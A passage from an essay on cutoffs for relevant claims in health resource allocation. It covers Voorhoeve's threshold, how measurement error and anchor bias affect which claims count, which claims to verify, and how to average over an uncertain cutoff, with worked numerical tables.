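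For a condition that lasts 60 years, the Council's line comes to 6 DALYs, 18 times Voorhoeve's line of 0.33 DALY. Voorhoeve's line is about 0.0055 of the 60 years lost in an early death. If a claim's strength were proportional to years lost, a mild impairment at 0.012 would exceed that ratio and count against a death, contrary to Tomlin's example. Voorhoeve admits that everyday ethics doesn't supply a precise line.

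Like Hausman, John Broome objects that health services already treat minor ailments. British hospitals hand out painkillers for headaches, and the money spent on them could eventually cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that comfort can help patients recover, and that conditions that are usually minor can be serious for a few people. For example, a toenail infection occasionally leads to a dangerous infection. If picking out the patients at risk would be inefficient, treating everyone may be the best way to protect them, and their claims are relevant.

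An allocator that stores one average strength per condition would miss such patients. Suppose a million people have a condition, and one in a thousand has a claim of strength 12 while the rest have claims of strength 0.01. The average is about 0.022, so the system would exclude everyone, including the thousand people whose claims total 12,000.

### Errors near the cutoff

Even with an agreed cutoff, the system can apply it only to estimated strengths. Suppose a million people have claims with a true strength of 9.5, and the system measures each with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the cutoff is 10, about 310,000 of these claims will appear relevant. At their measured strengths they add almost 3.3 million to the total, the equivalent of 33,000 deaths, when they should add nothing. In a plain sum the errors mostly cancel, and the total would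 be about 9.5 million with a standard error of 1,000.

The table shows how many claims per million the system would wrongly count.

| True strength | Standard error 0.5 | Standard error 1 | Standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 23,000 | 160,000 |
| 9 | 23,000 | 160,000 | 310,000 |
| 9.5 | 160,000 | 310,000 | 400,000 |

Measurement errors can also exclude claims that should count. Severe impairments have a strength of 11, so with a standard error of 1 the system would wrongly exclude about 16 percent of them. Ten severe impairments would then count for about 95 on average, too little to outweigh a death.

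Noise therefore turns a hard cutoff into something like the smooth gate described earlier. A claim's weight, averaged over the errors, rises gradually around the cutoff, much as it would under a sigmoid with a width of about 0.006. A designer who adds a sigmoid to noisy measurements smooths the cutoff twice. Normally distributed errors don't produce the sigmoid's long tail, though, because they almost never cause a headache of 0.01 to be measured as 10.

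An error in the anchor is more serious because it shifts the cutoff for everyone at once, so it can't average out. Using the highest reading as the anchor also biases the cutoff upward. Suppose 10,000 people are dying, each with a true strength of 100, and the standard error is 5. The highest reading will typically be about 119, which raises the cutoff from 10 to 11.9 and excludes every severe impairment with a true and measured strength of 11. A designer can avoid this bias by giving death a standard value.

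### Which claims to check

Checking every claim carefully would usually cost too much. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) works out whom to check when a programme can verify only some people's needs. The paper assumes that each person either needs help or doesn't. A predictive model gives each person's probability of need, *μ*, and a check reveals whether they need help. The programme can check a share *α* of the population and help a share *β*.

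Without checks, the best policy is to help the people with the highest probabilities until the budget runs out. With checks, the best policy has three parts:

- help everyone above an upper limit without checking them;
- check everyone in a band just below that limit, and help those who turn out to need it;
- leave out everyone below the band.

Checking people at the top wastes checks because most of them need help anyway, and checking people at the bottom rarely finds anyone to help. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that the best band of people to check always contains the cutoff the programme would have used without checks.

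For example, suppose that a million people's probabilities of being in need are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the programme can help 300,000 people and check 100,000. Without checks, it helps everyone above 0.70, and 255,000 of them are in need. With checks, it helps everyone above about 0.77, checks those between 0.67 and 0.77, and helps the ones it finds to be in need. It still helps 300,000 people, but about 274,000 of them are in need.

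The proof doesn't carry over directly to a relevance cutoff, because it assumes that need is all or nothing, that the probabilities are as accurate as the data allow, and that one person's need doesn't change whether another's counts. But the basic idea is still useful, because better measurement matters most when it could change the decision. With a standard error of 1 and a cutoff of 10, the system will misclassify fewer than 3 percent of claims whose true strength is below 8 or above 12, so most checks should go to claims that appear to lie between those values. The anchor should come first, since it determines where that range is.

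If a million people have the same condition and their scores differ only because of measurement error, measuring a sample is enough. The average of 1,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a true score of 9.5 from a cutoff of 10. The system can then exclude the whole group instead of mistakenly counting 310,000 of them. But a larger sample wouldn't correct a questionnaire that exaggerates everyone's condition by half a point.

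### Uncertainty about the cutoff itself

Better measurement doesn't tell the designer where the cutoff should be. Suppose the designer thinks cutoffs of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely to be right. The designer could use only the middle value, or could score each option under all three cutoffs and average the results, which weights each claim by the probability that it is relevant.

The table shows how many claims it takes to outweigh one death. The last column assigns a 1 percent probability to full aggregation and divides the rest equally among the three cutoffs.

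| Strength of each claim | Only 0.1 | Average of three | With 1 percent for full aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 (severe impairment) | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | No number | 51 | 50 |
| 1.2 (mild impairment) | No number | No number | 8,334 |
| 0.01 (headache) | No number | No number | 1,000,001 |

Averaging makes the jumps smaller, so a claim just above 0.1 no longer goes from no weight to full weight. But 51 claims of strength 6 now outweigh a death, even though the designer thinks there is a two-thirds chance that no number of them should. A 1 percent chance that full aggregation is correct is enough for a million headaches to outweigh a life. If the probability were instead 12 percent, the share of full aggregators in the UK survey, 83,334 headaches would be enough.

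The designer could instead apply each cutoff separately and choose the option that wins under most of them. A small probability of full aggregation then can't determine the outcome. But in a choice between one death and a group with identical weaker claims, this gives the same answer as using the middle cutoff alone, so the full jump at 0.1 returns.
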